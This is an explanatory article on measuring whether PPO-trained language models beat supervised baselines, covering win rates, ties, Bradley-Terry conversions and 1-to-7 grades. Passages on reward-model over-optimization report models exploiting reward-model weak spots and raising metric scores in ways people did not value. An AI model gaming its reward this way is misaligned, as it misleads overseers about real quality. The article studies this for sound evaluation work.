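# Measuring whether reinforcement-learned language models improve on supervised baselines: win rates, rated scores and their reliability

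## What is compared: the supervised model, the PPO model and the evaluation

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. Training on a large body of text makes the model fluent, but it may continue a question without answering it. Developers therefore train it further, usually in two stages. In the first, they train it on example answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second stage is expensive, so developers want to know how much it improved the model. They tend to report the result as a percentage that shows how much more often people preferred the new model's answers, or how much higher people graded them.

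### The two models

The example answers usually come from people. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, whose answers to some 13,000 prompts served as examples. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the example becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The result is the supervised baseline, or SFT model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained models to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that this objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an odd choice of synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones.

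The second stage needs a score for answers that nobody wrote in advance. The main training runs of Stiennon and colleagues went through a million summaries each, far more than people could judge, so a reward model stands in for the people. To build one, developers collect comparisons: a person reads a prompt $x$ with two answers and picks the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised baseline with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training minimises

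$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all comparisons and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference between two scores into a probability. In words, the answer that the person picked should score so far above the other that the pick looks likely. A lead of 0 means even odds, a lead of 1 a 73% chance that a person picks that answer, and a lead of 2 a chance of 88%. Only the difference enters the loss. One could add 100 to every score and nothing would change, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the summaries that the Reddit posters had written themselves.

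Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trains a copy of the supervised baseline to raise this score. The copy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the answer more probable if the score beat expectations and less probable if it fell short, in small steps. The reward that PPO maximises carries a deduction:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{PPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

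The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer, and $\beta$ sets the size of the deduction. An answer that is ten times as likely under the PPO model as under the baseline loses $2.3\beta$ points. The deduction is called a KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over the PPO model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one model's distribution of answers has moved from another's. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this penalty to keep the model within the range of texts where the reward model is still valid. The penalty also discourages the model from collapsing into one stock answer.

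In the larger final model of Stiennon and colleagues, with 6.7 billion parameters, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the divergence from the supervised baseline ended at 14 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Over a summary of 48 tokens, the upper limit of the task, this corresponds to each token being about a third more probable, on average, than under the baseline.

A "PPO model" may also have had other training. The standard InstructGPT models were trained on ordinary pretraining text during the PPO stage, to offset declines on public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues saw no large change in human preference as a result.

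### From one prompt to a claim

Stiennon and colleagues printed several posts with each model's summary and its grades. In one that illustrates the procedure, a 20-year-old with two jobs forgot to tell her boss at one of them about her schedule at the other. She now has no shifts this week and asks how to redeem herself.

Both models first summarise the post using the same decoding rule, which turns probabilities into text. The temperature was zero for all models, so each model always chose the most probable next token and had one fixed answer to each prompt. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline produced the false claim that the boss had scheduled her for the wrong week. The PPO model of the same size described the missing shifts correctly and included her wish to make amends.

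A rater then judges the answers. In a comparison, the rater reads both answers, and Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the order in which they appeared. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, which exposes ambiguities that a reader who knows the post would miss. The raters then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. In a grading task, the rater scores each summary separately. For the post about the boss, the supervised baseline's summary got 3 out of 7 overall and the PPO model's got 5.

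On one of two further posts in the same appendix, the supervised model's summary was graded 2 and the PPO model's 7. On the other, both were graded 7. The PPO model's lead over the three posts is therefore 2, 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.3, which would fall to 1 without the second post. A real evaluation averages over many more prompts and over multiple raters. A main finding of the 2020 study was that raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, or a relative improvement of 42% (18/43).

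### The quantity sought

Nobody needs those particular Reddit posts summarised again. The claim is of interest because it concerns the population of prompts from which the evaluation set came, and the population of people whose judgement counts. Write $q_h(x,y)$ for the quality that rater $h$ finds in answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The quantity sought is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x,h}\big[\,q_h(x, y_{\text{PPO}}) - q_h(x, y_{\text{SFT}})\,\big],$$

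the expected difference in quality when one draws both the prompt and the rater at random from their populations. Where decoding involves chance, the average runs over the possible answers as well.

An evaluation estimates $\Delta$ by the mean difference over the prompts and raters it happened to use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its statistical treatment on this distinction between the estimate and the underlying quantity, treating test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population". The estimate can be far from $\Delta$. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, two runs of the same model under random decoding can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that only 16.0% of them used any statistical testing.

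The evaluation also requires choosing whose prompts to test and who will rate the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, so their estimate applies to new users of the same service. Their raters were contractors, though, and a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the customer wanted. Ziegler and colleagues thought it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workers whose choices had trained it, since the model may have learned quirks of the labelling process.

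Results also vary between training runs, and evaluating on more prompts does not remove this variation. Ziegler and colleagues left the error bars off one of their charts because they had no estimate of the randomness between runs, which they considered the largest source of variance. Comparing one PPO model with one baseline estimates only the difference between those two models. Determining whether PPO would do as well a second time requires more training runs.

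### Two instruments: win rate and rated score

The win rate is the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's answer to that of a stated opponent, with a stated rule for ties. Stiennon and colleagues used the original poster's summary as the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised baseline with 175 billion parameters, because its performance was near the middle of the models compared, and reported a win rate of 73.4% for InstructGPT. Comparisons suit human raters, who had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute numbers in early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, and the win rate depends on the choice of opponent. On the post about the boss, the poster's own summary got 6 out of 7. A rater who followed the grades would have preferred it to both models' summaries, so the win rate would not have reflected the two-point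 gap between the models.

A rated score is a rater's grade for a single answer on a fixed scale, from 1 to 7 in both the 2020 and the 2022 study. The instructions of Stiennon and colleagues described three of the overall grades: 1 for a terrible summary, 4 for an okay one with much room for improvement and 7 for an excellent one. Raters also graded accuracy, coverage and coherence separately. Because raters can grade an answer without comparing it to another, grades help where direct comparison is awkward. For instance, the researchers used grades when they tested their Reddit-trained models on news articles, because the summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. A study can report the mean grade or the share of answers at the top of the scale. On Reddit posts, raters gave a 7 to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model and 20% of those from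 the supervised baseline of the same size.

### Why the reward model's score cannot be the measure

Scoring answers with the reward model takes little effort, but a higher average score cannot establish that the answers improved, because PPO is trained to raise that score. A rise shows that the optimizer works. The answers may be better, or they may only contain more of whatever the reward model overvalues. A percentage gain in the score is also meaningless, because the score's zero is arbitrary. Reward models do have weak spots that PPO could exploit. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the title of a post with the same title repeated twice, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the single title higher in only 58.4% of cases.

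They also tested the effect of increasing optimization by training PPO models with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier reward model and asking raters to compare the summaries with the reference answers. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgement, an effect known as over-optimization. At a divergence of about 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models, the output is barely English. The summary of a post from a 28-year-old who would like to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with phrases that recur almost unchanged in summaries of very different posts.

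Human judgements cost too much to trace this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore put a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in the place of the people. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and PPO optimized against the small ones. The gold score rose and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

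$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The first term is a steady gain and the second a drag that grows faster than the gain, so that the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. The KL penalty helped less than one might hope. It acted like an early stop to training: at a given divergence the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A gold model is not a person, and the exact curve need not carry over to human raters. The rise and fall itself had already appeared with human raters in 2020.

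The reward model's score can overstate the gain even while true quality is still rising. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues work through, the score is true quality plus independent noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. When both are normally distributed, the true gain is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the rise in score is real. True quality would never fall in this case, so the observed decline must have some additional cause.

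Later work ties the limit to the amount of human data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the baseline adds no true quality and risks over-optimization. They support the law with experiments in which a gold model again replaces people. Methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve of Gao and colleagues to such methods, measuring quality by win rates from the language model GPT-4.

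Many current systems use other algorithms in place of PPO. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws several answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. In mathematics or programming, where a program can often check the answer, developers can count correct solutions before and after training. Open-ended requests have no such check, so researchers have turned to language models as judges (LLM judges) in place of the reward model, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes. *Ministral 3* (2026) starts GRPO from the supervised model and, for general chat, has an LLM judge check each answer against a list of criteria. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the answer satisfies. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026)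 describes a version that weights the criteria by importance, while the GRPO runs in *MatrixReward* (2026) use a single overall score from the judge. In each case training raises the judge's score, so evidence that the answers improved has to come from judgements outside the training loop.

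## Win rates: opponents, ties and conversion to a head-to-head result

Let raters compare a PPO model's answers with an opponent's on $n$ prompts. If the PPO model wins $W$ of the comparisons, ties $T$ and loses $L$, its win rate with half credit for ties is

$$w = \frac{W + T/2}{n}.$$

With half credit the two sides' win rates add up to 100%, and two equally good models get 50% each however often they tie. Chess scores draws the same way. Some evaluations drop the ties and report $w' = W/(W+L)$. If $t = T/n$ is the share of ties, then

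$$w' - \tfrac12 = \frac{w - \tfrac12}{1-t},$$

so dropping ties never changes which model leads, but it stretches the lead. With 45 wins, 30 ties and 25 losses, half credit gives 60% and dropping the ties gives 64%. An evaluation that counts only outright wins would report 45%, which looks like a defeat.

Dropping ties also hides how often the models differ. One PPO model might win 20 of 100 comparisons, tie 70 and lose 10, while another wins 60, ties 10 and loses 30. Both have a 67% win rate if ties are dropped, but counting each tie as half a win gives them 55% and 65%. The first model's rate is lower because raters could seldom tell its answers from the opponent's.

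The number of ties depends partly on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to give ties when two outputs were of similar quality, and dropped those ties when they trained the reward model, whose loss function requires a winner and a loser. If raters can't declare a tie and favour the longer of two similarly good answers, the wordier model gets wins that would otherwise have been ties.

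Evaluations with several raters per pair also need a rule for combining their votes. Suppose three raters judge each pair, and each independently has a 60% chance of preferring the PPO model's answer. Averaging their votes gives a win rate of 60%, but taking the majority vote on each prompt gives 65%.

### The choice of opponent

The simplest design compares the PPO model with the supervised baseline. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, this gave the 73.4% win rate mentioned earlier, with a 95% margin of error of ±2 points. The same study's main findings include two other figures, 85 ± 3% and 71 ± 4%, that are easy to mistake for this one. The 85% figure is the win rate against GPT-3, the pretrained model from which InstructGPT descends. GPT-3 had gone through neither supervised fine-tuning nor PPO, so this figure reflects both stages together.

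In the second, the opponent was GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, a prefix that makes the model more likely to follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for good prefixes, and the one with the highest reward-model score was chosen. This small effort lowered InstructGPT's win rate by 14 points. An opponent's strength depends on how much effort the evaluators put into it, which matters when the opponent is a baseline they hope to beat.

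The 73.4% figure compares two training recipes that both begin with GPT-3, so even it does not isolate the PPO stage exactly. The supervised baseline was trained on the example answers for 16 passes. PPO started from a different model, trained on them for two passes with 10% ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues tried several such starting points and found that the choice had fairly little effect on PPO's results, so the difference may not matter much.

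Comparing every pair of models takes a lot of work when there are many models. The InstructGPT study had five kinds of model in three sizes, which makes 105 possible pairs, while comparing every model with one common opponent takes only 14 comparisons. The study used the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline as that opponent, so its main results don't directly compare the smaller PPO models with baselines of their own size. Readers can only infer the effect of PPO on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by comparing its win rate against the large baseline with the small supervised model's win rate against the same opponent.

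Stiennon and colleagues use a reference answer in the same way. The 61% and 43% reported earlier are both win rates against the posters' own summaries, but the PPO model is also smaller than the supervised model. If larger supervised models write better summaries, as one would expect, the 18-point gap understates the effect of PPO at equal size. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for length, which lowered its win rate by about 5 points.

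A human reference makes the result easy to understand, since a win rate above 50% means the model did better than a person, but how much that means depends on how well the person wrote. On news articles, raters preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, so a model could beat this reference by copying. The Reddit references were harder to beat, partly because Stiennon and colleagues chose to keep only those of 24 to 48 tokens. Their reward model later scored the discarded ones more than 0.5 nats lower on average, so both models would probably have had higher win rates against them.

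### From two win rates to one

The 61% and 43% win rates were both measured against a common opponent, so estimating how often the PPO model would beat the supervised model requires an assumption about how the two results combine. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that odds multiply along a chain. A win rate of $w$ corresponds to odds of $w/(1-w)$, so 75% means odds of 3 to 1. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1.

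When this rule holds for every chain, one number per model is enough to describe all the results. Let $\theta_i$ be the logarithm of model $i$'s odds against the reference answer. Since odds multiply, their logarithms add, and the log odds of $i$ against $j$ are $\theta_i - \theta_j$. Turning the odds back into a probability gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}} = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

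The reward model's loss uses the same function, with scores for single answers instead of whole models. The function can also be derived by assuming that raters perceive each answer's quality with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the difference between two of them follows exactly this S-shaped curve.

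For the summaries, the PPO model's odds against the reference are 61/39, or 1.56, and the supervised model's are 43/57, or 0.75. The ratio is 2.07. The implied head-to-head win rate for the PPO model is therefore

$$\frac{2.07}{1+2.07} \approx 67\%.$$

Leaderboards often express such results in Elo points, after the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The conversion is

$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w},$$

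where $D$ is the lead in points. Odds of 10 to 1 make 400 points, which is purely a convention. The PPO model comes out 78 points above the reference and the supervised model 49 points below it, so the PPO model leads by 127. InstructGPT's 73.4% against the supervised baseline is a lead of 176 points. Elo points contain no information beyond the odds, but they are easier to add and subtract.

Under this model, the win rates also depend on the strength of the reference summaries. If every reference summary had been 0.5 nats weaker, both language models' odds of winning would rise by a factor of about 1.65, and their win rates would rise from 61% and 43% to 72% and 55%. The ratio of the two win rates would fall from 1.42 to 1.30, although neither language model had changed. The main advantage of converting to a head-to-head result is that the strength of the reference cancels out, so the implied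 result would stay at 67%.

When the win rates are close to 50%, adding the gap between them to 50% gives almost the same answer as the conversion. Here the gap is 18 points, which gives 68%. An indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one with the same number of judgements, because it splits the judgements into two groups and the sampling errors of both affect the result. If the errors are independent and the win rates are near 50%, it needs about four times as many judgements to reach the same precision.

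### A test of the conversion

The InstructGPT study contains the figures needed to test a Bradley–Terry prediction. Ouyang and colleagues trained two further versions of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are collections of public language tasks combined with instructions. They compared both versions with the supervised baseline and directly with InstructGPT. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates against the baseline, including InstructGPT's 73.4%, predict the results of the direct comparisons.

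| Opponent of InstructGPT | Opponent's win rate against the supervised baseline | InstructGPT's predicted win rate | InstructGPT's measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN model | 29.8 ± 2% | 87% | 78 ± 4% |
| T0 model | 26.8 ± 2% | 88% | 79 ± 4% |

Both predictions are about 9 points too high, roughly twice what the margins of error would explain. In each case, the conversion overstates InstructGPT's lead by more than 100 Elo points. The prediction for few-shot GPT-3 also looks too high. Ouyang and colleagues rank it below the supervised baseline, so under the model InstructGPT should beat it more than 73.4% of the time. The measured figure was 71%, but this difference is within the margin of error.

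The results give a consistent ranking: InstructGPT beats the supervised baseline, the baseline beats the FLAN and T0 models, and InstructGPT beats those two as well. Only the sizes of the leads don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, and variation between prompts is enough to produce such a misfit. For example, three models might write equally good answers to half of all prompts, while on the other half A always beats B and B always beats C. If ties count as half a win, A gets 75% against B, and B gets 75% against C. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds, 3 times 3, and predicts 90% for A against C. The true figure is 75%, because A beats C on half the prompts and ties on the rest. Bradley–Terry can therefore hold for the answers to each single prompt and still fail for win rates averaged over prompts.

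This explanation can fit the InstructGPT figures. If every comparison is a toss-up on 40% of prompts and odds multiply on the rest, the predictions become 79% for both opponents, very close to what raters reported. This is weak support, because the 40% was itself fitted to two results that barely differ, but it shows that an ordinary mixture of prompts could account for the misfit. The same assumption still gives 67% for the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, because their win rates are not far enough from 50% for the correction to matter.

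### Preferences that go in circles

The conversion fails altogether when preferences are not transitive, as when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Win rates averaged over prompts can form such a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for facts, a third for stories and a third for code. Raters rank the models, from best to worst, A > B > C on facts, B > C > A on stories and C > A > B on code. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

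Against B, the common opponent, A wins 67% of the time and C wins 33%. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually loses to C 67% of the time. No model in this example is the best, and which one appears best depends on the opponent. The same can happen with three groups of raters instead of three kinds of prompt.

A single rater can also have circular preferences on a single prompt. Suppose summary A has no errors and 45 tokens, B has one small error and 35 tokens, and C has two small errors and 25 tokens. A rater who overlooks a difference of one small error and then picks the shorter text will prefer B to A and C to B, but will prefer A to C because a difference of two small errors is too large to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank all the outputs for a prompt together, which prevents this kind of circularity but not circularity in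 the averages over prompts.

The ranking of models seems to change with the prompts. In the InstructGPT study, the supervised baseline ranked above GPT-3 on customers' prompts. But on 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing how toxic a model's continuations are, raters liked the supervised baseline least of three models of the same size, including GPT-3. Its continuations were the least toxic but also the least coherent with the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they were very short or degenerate. The raters had different instructions for this task, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

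Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A against B, B against C and C against A multiply to 1, which gives a quick check on any triangle of results. In the example with facts, stories and code, the product is 8. For InstructGPT, the supervised baseline and the FLAN model it is 1.8, and with the T0 model in place of FLAN it is 2.0. Neither InstructGPT triangle is a true circle, which would require all three odds to be above 1. The check needs all three comparisons, and a study that compares two models only with a common opponent has just two.

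If every rater ranks the three answers to a prompt consistently and without ties, the win rates of 61% for the PPO model and 43% for the supervised model against the reference are compatible with any head-to-head win rate for the PPO model from 18% to 100%. Both models might beat the reference on the same 43% of prompts and lose to it on another 39%, and on those 82% either model could be better. On the remaining 18%, the PPO model beats the reference and the reference beats the supervised model, so the PPO model must be better. At the low end of the range, the supervised model would usually beat the PPO model, even though the PPO model usually beats the reference and the reference usually beats the supervised model. This is unlikely, since raters who graded the summaries one at a time also favoured the PPO models on every dimension. Still, narrowing the range to about 67% depends mostly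 on the conversion model's assumption.

### Recent comparisons

Newer studies often take their win rates from automated tests such as AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) used AlpacaEval to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLSR, a form of reinforcement learning that uses the same example answers. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the model's answer and the example answer, so RLSR needs no learned reward model. RLSR can replace supervised fine-tuning or follow it, but only the second arrangement adds reinforcement learning to a supervised model, as PPO does in the 2020 and 2022 studies.

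The abstract gives AlpacaEval win rates of 26.34% for RLSR and 21.01% for supervised fine-tuning, both with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-7B and the INFINITY dataset. These figures are length-controlled, meaning they are corrected for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. The unadjusted figures are closer together. The head-to-head results in the table below are Bradley–Terry conversions.

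| Training of Qwen-7B | Length-controlled win rate | Implied result against supervised model | Unadjusted win rate | Implied result against supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 21.01% | 50% | 19.56% | 50% |
| RLSR only | 26.34% | 57% | 22.57% | 55% |
| Supervised, then RLSR | 30.73% | 63% | 22.64% | 55% |

Adding RLSR to the supervised model looks considerably better than replacing supervised fine-tuning with RLSR, but only after correcting for length. With the 32-billion-parameter model, whether RLSR alone beats supervised fine-tuning also depends on the correction. After training on the TULU dataset, RLSR led by 19.11% to 14.09% with length control but trailed by 10.33% to 10.85% without it. On INFINITY, RLSR trailed by 35.94% to 37.10% with length control but led by 32.33% to 29.57% without it. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and INFINITY, supervised fine-tuning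 won with and without length control.

The evidence for reinforcement learning as an additional stage is more consistent. Wang and colleagues compared it with a supervised model in 12 settings, covering every combination of three base models, two datasets and two embedding models, and both kinds of win rate rose in all 12.

Every win rate in their AlpacaEval results is below 50%, so the opponent, which the results table does not identify, was stronger than all of these models. Gains are hard to compare when the opponent is much stronger than the models. The added stage raised the length-controlled win rate of the Llama model trained on TULU from 4.08% to 10.82%, and that of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on INFINITY from 37.10% to 45.28%. Qwen gained more percentage points, 8.2 against 6.7, but the Bradley–Terry conversion gives a head-to-head win rate of 74% for Llama and only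 58% for Qwen. The conversion for Llama depends on the rare prompts where a weak model beats a strong one, and the InstructGPT figures suggest that Bradley–Terry exaggerates when win rates are far from 50%. Directly comparing the models before and after the added stage would have avoided the problem.

### What a win leaves out

A win rate estimates how often one answer is better than another, while $\Delta$, the quantity sought, is the average difference in quality. A model can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. If a PPO model's answers are 1 point better than the baseline's on 60 prompts and 3 points worse on 40, its win rate is 60% but $\Delta$ is −0.6 points. This could happen when training improves most answers slightly and makes some much worse, and a user might well prefer the baseline.

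The win rate also depends on how consistent the answers are. If the difference in quality varies over prompts according to a normal distribution with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$, the win rate is $\Phi(\Delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average lead of half a point gives a win rate of 69% when $s$ is 1 and 60% when $s$ is 2. A win rate of 67% corresponds to an average lead of a little under half a standard deviation, so the size of the lead in units of quality depends on $s$. A model that is already ahead can raise its win rate by becoming more consistent, without improving its average quality.

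Raters can report their confidence as well as a winner, as they did on the nine-point scale used by Stiennon and colleagues. Confidence does not measure the size of the difference, though, because a rater can be certain about a trivial flaw.

A win also doesn't show that the winning answer was good. Ouyang and colleagues asked both models why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 answered that eating socks gives a taste of enlightenment. InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain to come out of its altered state. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate a weakness, but a rater who has to pick one of these answers must give the win to one that accepts a false premise. Absolute measures catch such cases. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, yet on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models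 still made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some current studies therefore score models without an opponent. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train language models to talk with dementia patients simulated by another language model. They compare their variant of GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, PPO and standard GRPO, using the same 9-billion-parameter starting model, training data and compute budget for each. An LLM judge from a different model family scores every conversation in 200 held-out scenarios against checklists for care and dialogue quality. Safety is a separate, hard constraint during training, so progress on the care task cannot make up for a caregiver agent endorsing something dangerous. In a pairwise comparison, the less dangerous of two unsafe conversations would count as a win.

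## Rated quality scores: what a grade from 1 to 7 can and cannot say

Raters who grade a single answer have to turn its quality into a number, and averaging those numbers treats a step from 3 to 4 as equal to a step from 6 to 7. The grades also depend on the criteria in the raters' instructions.

### Axes and anchors

A rating task names one or more axes of quality and describes some points of the scale in words. These descriptions, called anchors, are meant to give different raters the same idea of what a 4 is. In shortened form, the anchors that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their four axes were:

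| Axis | Grade 1 | Grade 4 | Grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence: is the summary clear by itself? | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy: do its facts match the post? | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial claim without support in the post | Nothing incorrect or misleading |
| Coverage: does it include what matters? | Nothing relevant | At least one important piece missing | All the important information |
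| Overall: how well does it represent the post? | Terrible | Okay, but open to significant improvement | Excellent |

Raters had to work out the grades in between for themselves, except that any unsupported statement, however small, limited the accuracy grade to 5. This left no obvious use for a 6, and the instructions referred confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions.

The researchers graded a small set of summaries before writing the instructions, which included several summaries with the researchers' grades and explanations. A few raters tried out the task before the rest started. For news articles, the researchers asked raters to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points. A 5 for a news summary therefore may not reflect the same quality as a 5 for a Reddit summary.

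Rating answers on separate axes helps when they fail in different ways. In one post that Stiennon and colleagues picked as a hard case, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One machine-written summary covers her worries about the dresses and the bridal party but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four raters preferred the first summary and three the second. Judged by the vote alone, the summaries seem nearly equal in quality, but grades for accuracy and coverage would show what is wrong with each. To give an overall grade, a rater must still decide how much an error matters compared with an omission.

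Evaluators also choose how many answers a rater sees at once. A rater who sees a single answer can compare it only with the anchors and with remembered examples, so the grade remains usable when a new model is evaluated later. Showing several answers side by side makes small differences easier to notice. But a mediocre answer may then get a higher grade next to a bad one than next to a good one, and adding another model's answer could change the grades of the others.

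### The grades of the summaries

Raters gave an overall grade of 7 to 45% of the PPO model's summaries of Reddit posts, 23% of the posters' own summaries, and 20% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline, which had learned to imitate the posters' summaries. If raters graded both models on the same posts, then on at least 25% of those posts the PPO model got a 7 and the baseline did not. The PPO models' lead was largest on coverage, where longer summaries have an advantage.

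Grades also show whether a lead comes from many small differences or a few large ones. For news articles, raters gave the first three sentences an average of 6.23 for overall quality and the reference summary 5.54, a gap of 0.69 points. Stiennon and colleagues found this surprising and checked a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them (14%), the opening sentences led by 3 points or more, and leaving these cases out would have removed most of the gap, about 0.5 points.

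The large differences were justified. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point of the article, often because the writer assumed readers had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

### Human grades against automatic metrics

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on seven writing tasks, using small models of 117 or 220 million parameters. They trained both the pretrained model and the supervised baseline with PPO and with NLPO, their own variant of PPO that excludes improbable tokens during training. The reward was usually an automatic metric, such as the overlap between an answer and a reference text, rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons.

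For five of the tasks, three crowdworkers graded each text for quality (how well it suited the task) and fluency (how well written it was). Adding reinforcement learning to the supervised baseline improved these grades on three tasks: continuing film reviews, summarising news and describing tables. It improved scores on the automatic metrics for the same three tasks and for CommonGen, where the model has to write a sensible sentence using a given set of words. On everyday dialogue, it improved neither the grades nor the automatic scores.

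Ramamurthy and colleagues suspect that where human grades and metrics diverged, the models had learned to raise their metric scores in ways that people did not value. In a further experiment on CommonGen, the researchers replaced an overlap metric with a reward model trained on human comparisons. Raters preferred the new model's sentences in 682 cases and the metric-trained model's in 587, a win rate of 54%, which supports the idea that the choice of reward matters. The three successes may also be due more to NLPO than to PPO. In the overall ranking by human grades, the supervised baseline with NLPO came first, while the baseline alone was level with or ahead of the baseline with PPO.

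To decide which differences were real, the researchers used a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) followed by Tukey's test. The ANOVA asks whether the models' mean grades differ by more than the scatter of individual grades would produce by chance. Tukey's test then compares every pair. The film-review study had eight versions of the model plus human-written text, which makes 36 pairs, and 36 separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would raise about two false alarms even if nothing differed. Tukey's test avoids this by setting a stricter standard for the quantity

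$$q = \frac{|m_i - m_j|}{\sqrt{s^2/n}},$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the two mean grades, $s^2$ is the variance of grades within a model and $n$ is the number of grades per model. When $n$ is the same for every model, only the difference between the means varies from pair to pair. Equal differences must then have equal p values, a p value being the probability of so large a difference if the models were equally good.

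The published p values for film reviews do not follow this rule. On coherence, the supervised baseline beat PPO alone by 0.05 points, with a p value of 0.9, and beat the combination of supervised training and PPO by 0.06 points, with a p value of 0.001. Ramamurthy and colleagues state that each model had 100 texts with three grades each, so unequal numbers of grades cannot explain the gap between these p values. Elsewhere in the same table, a coherence difference of 0.137 has a p value of 0.776 and one of 0.30 has a p value of 0.035, so a difference of 0.06 should not be close to significant. Two differences of 0.32 also have different p values, 0.001 and 0.035.

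Most of the irregular values involve the two models that combine supervised and reinforcement learning. These models had 22 raters, compared with 27 to 29 for the others, so their grades might have come from a separate round. But a separate round would not explain why the same difference has different p values, so an error in the table seems likely.

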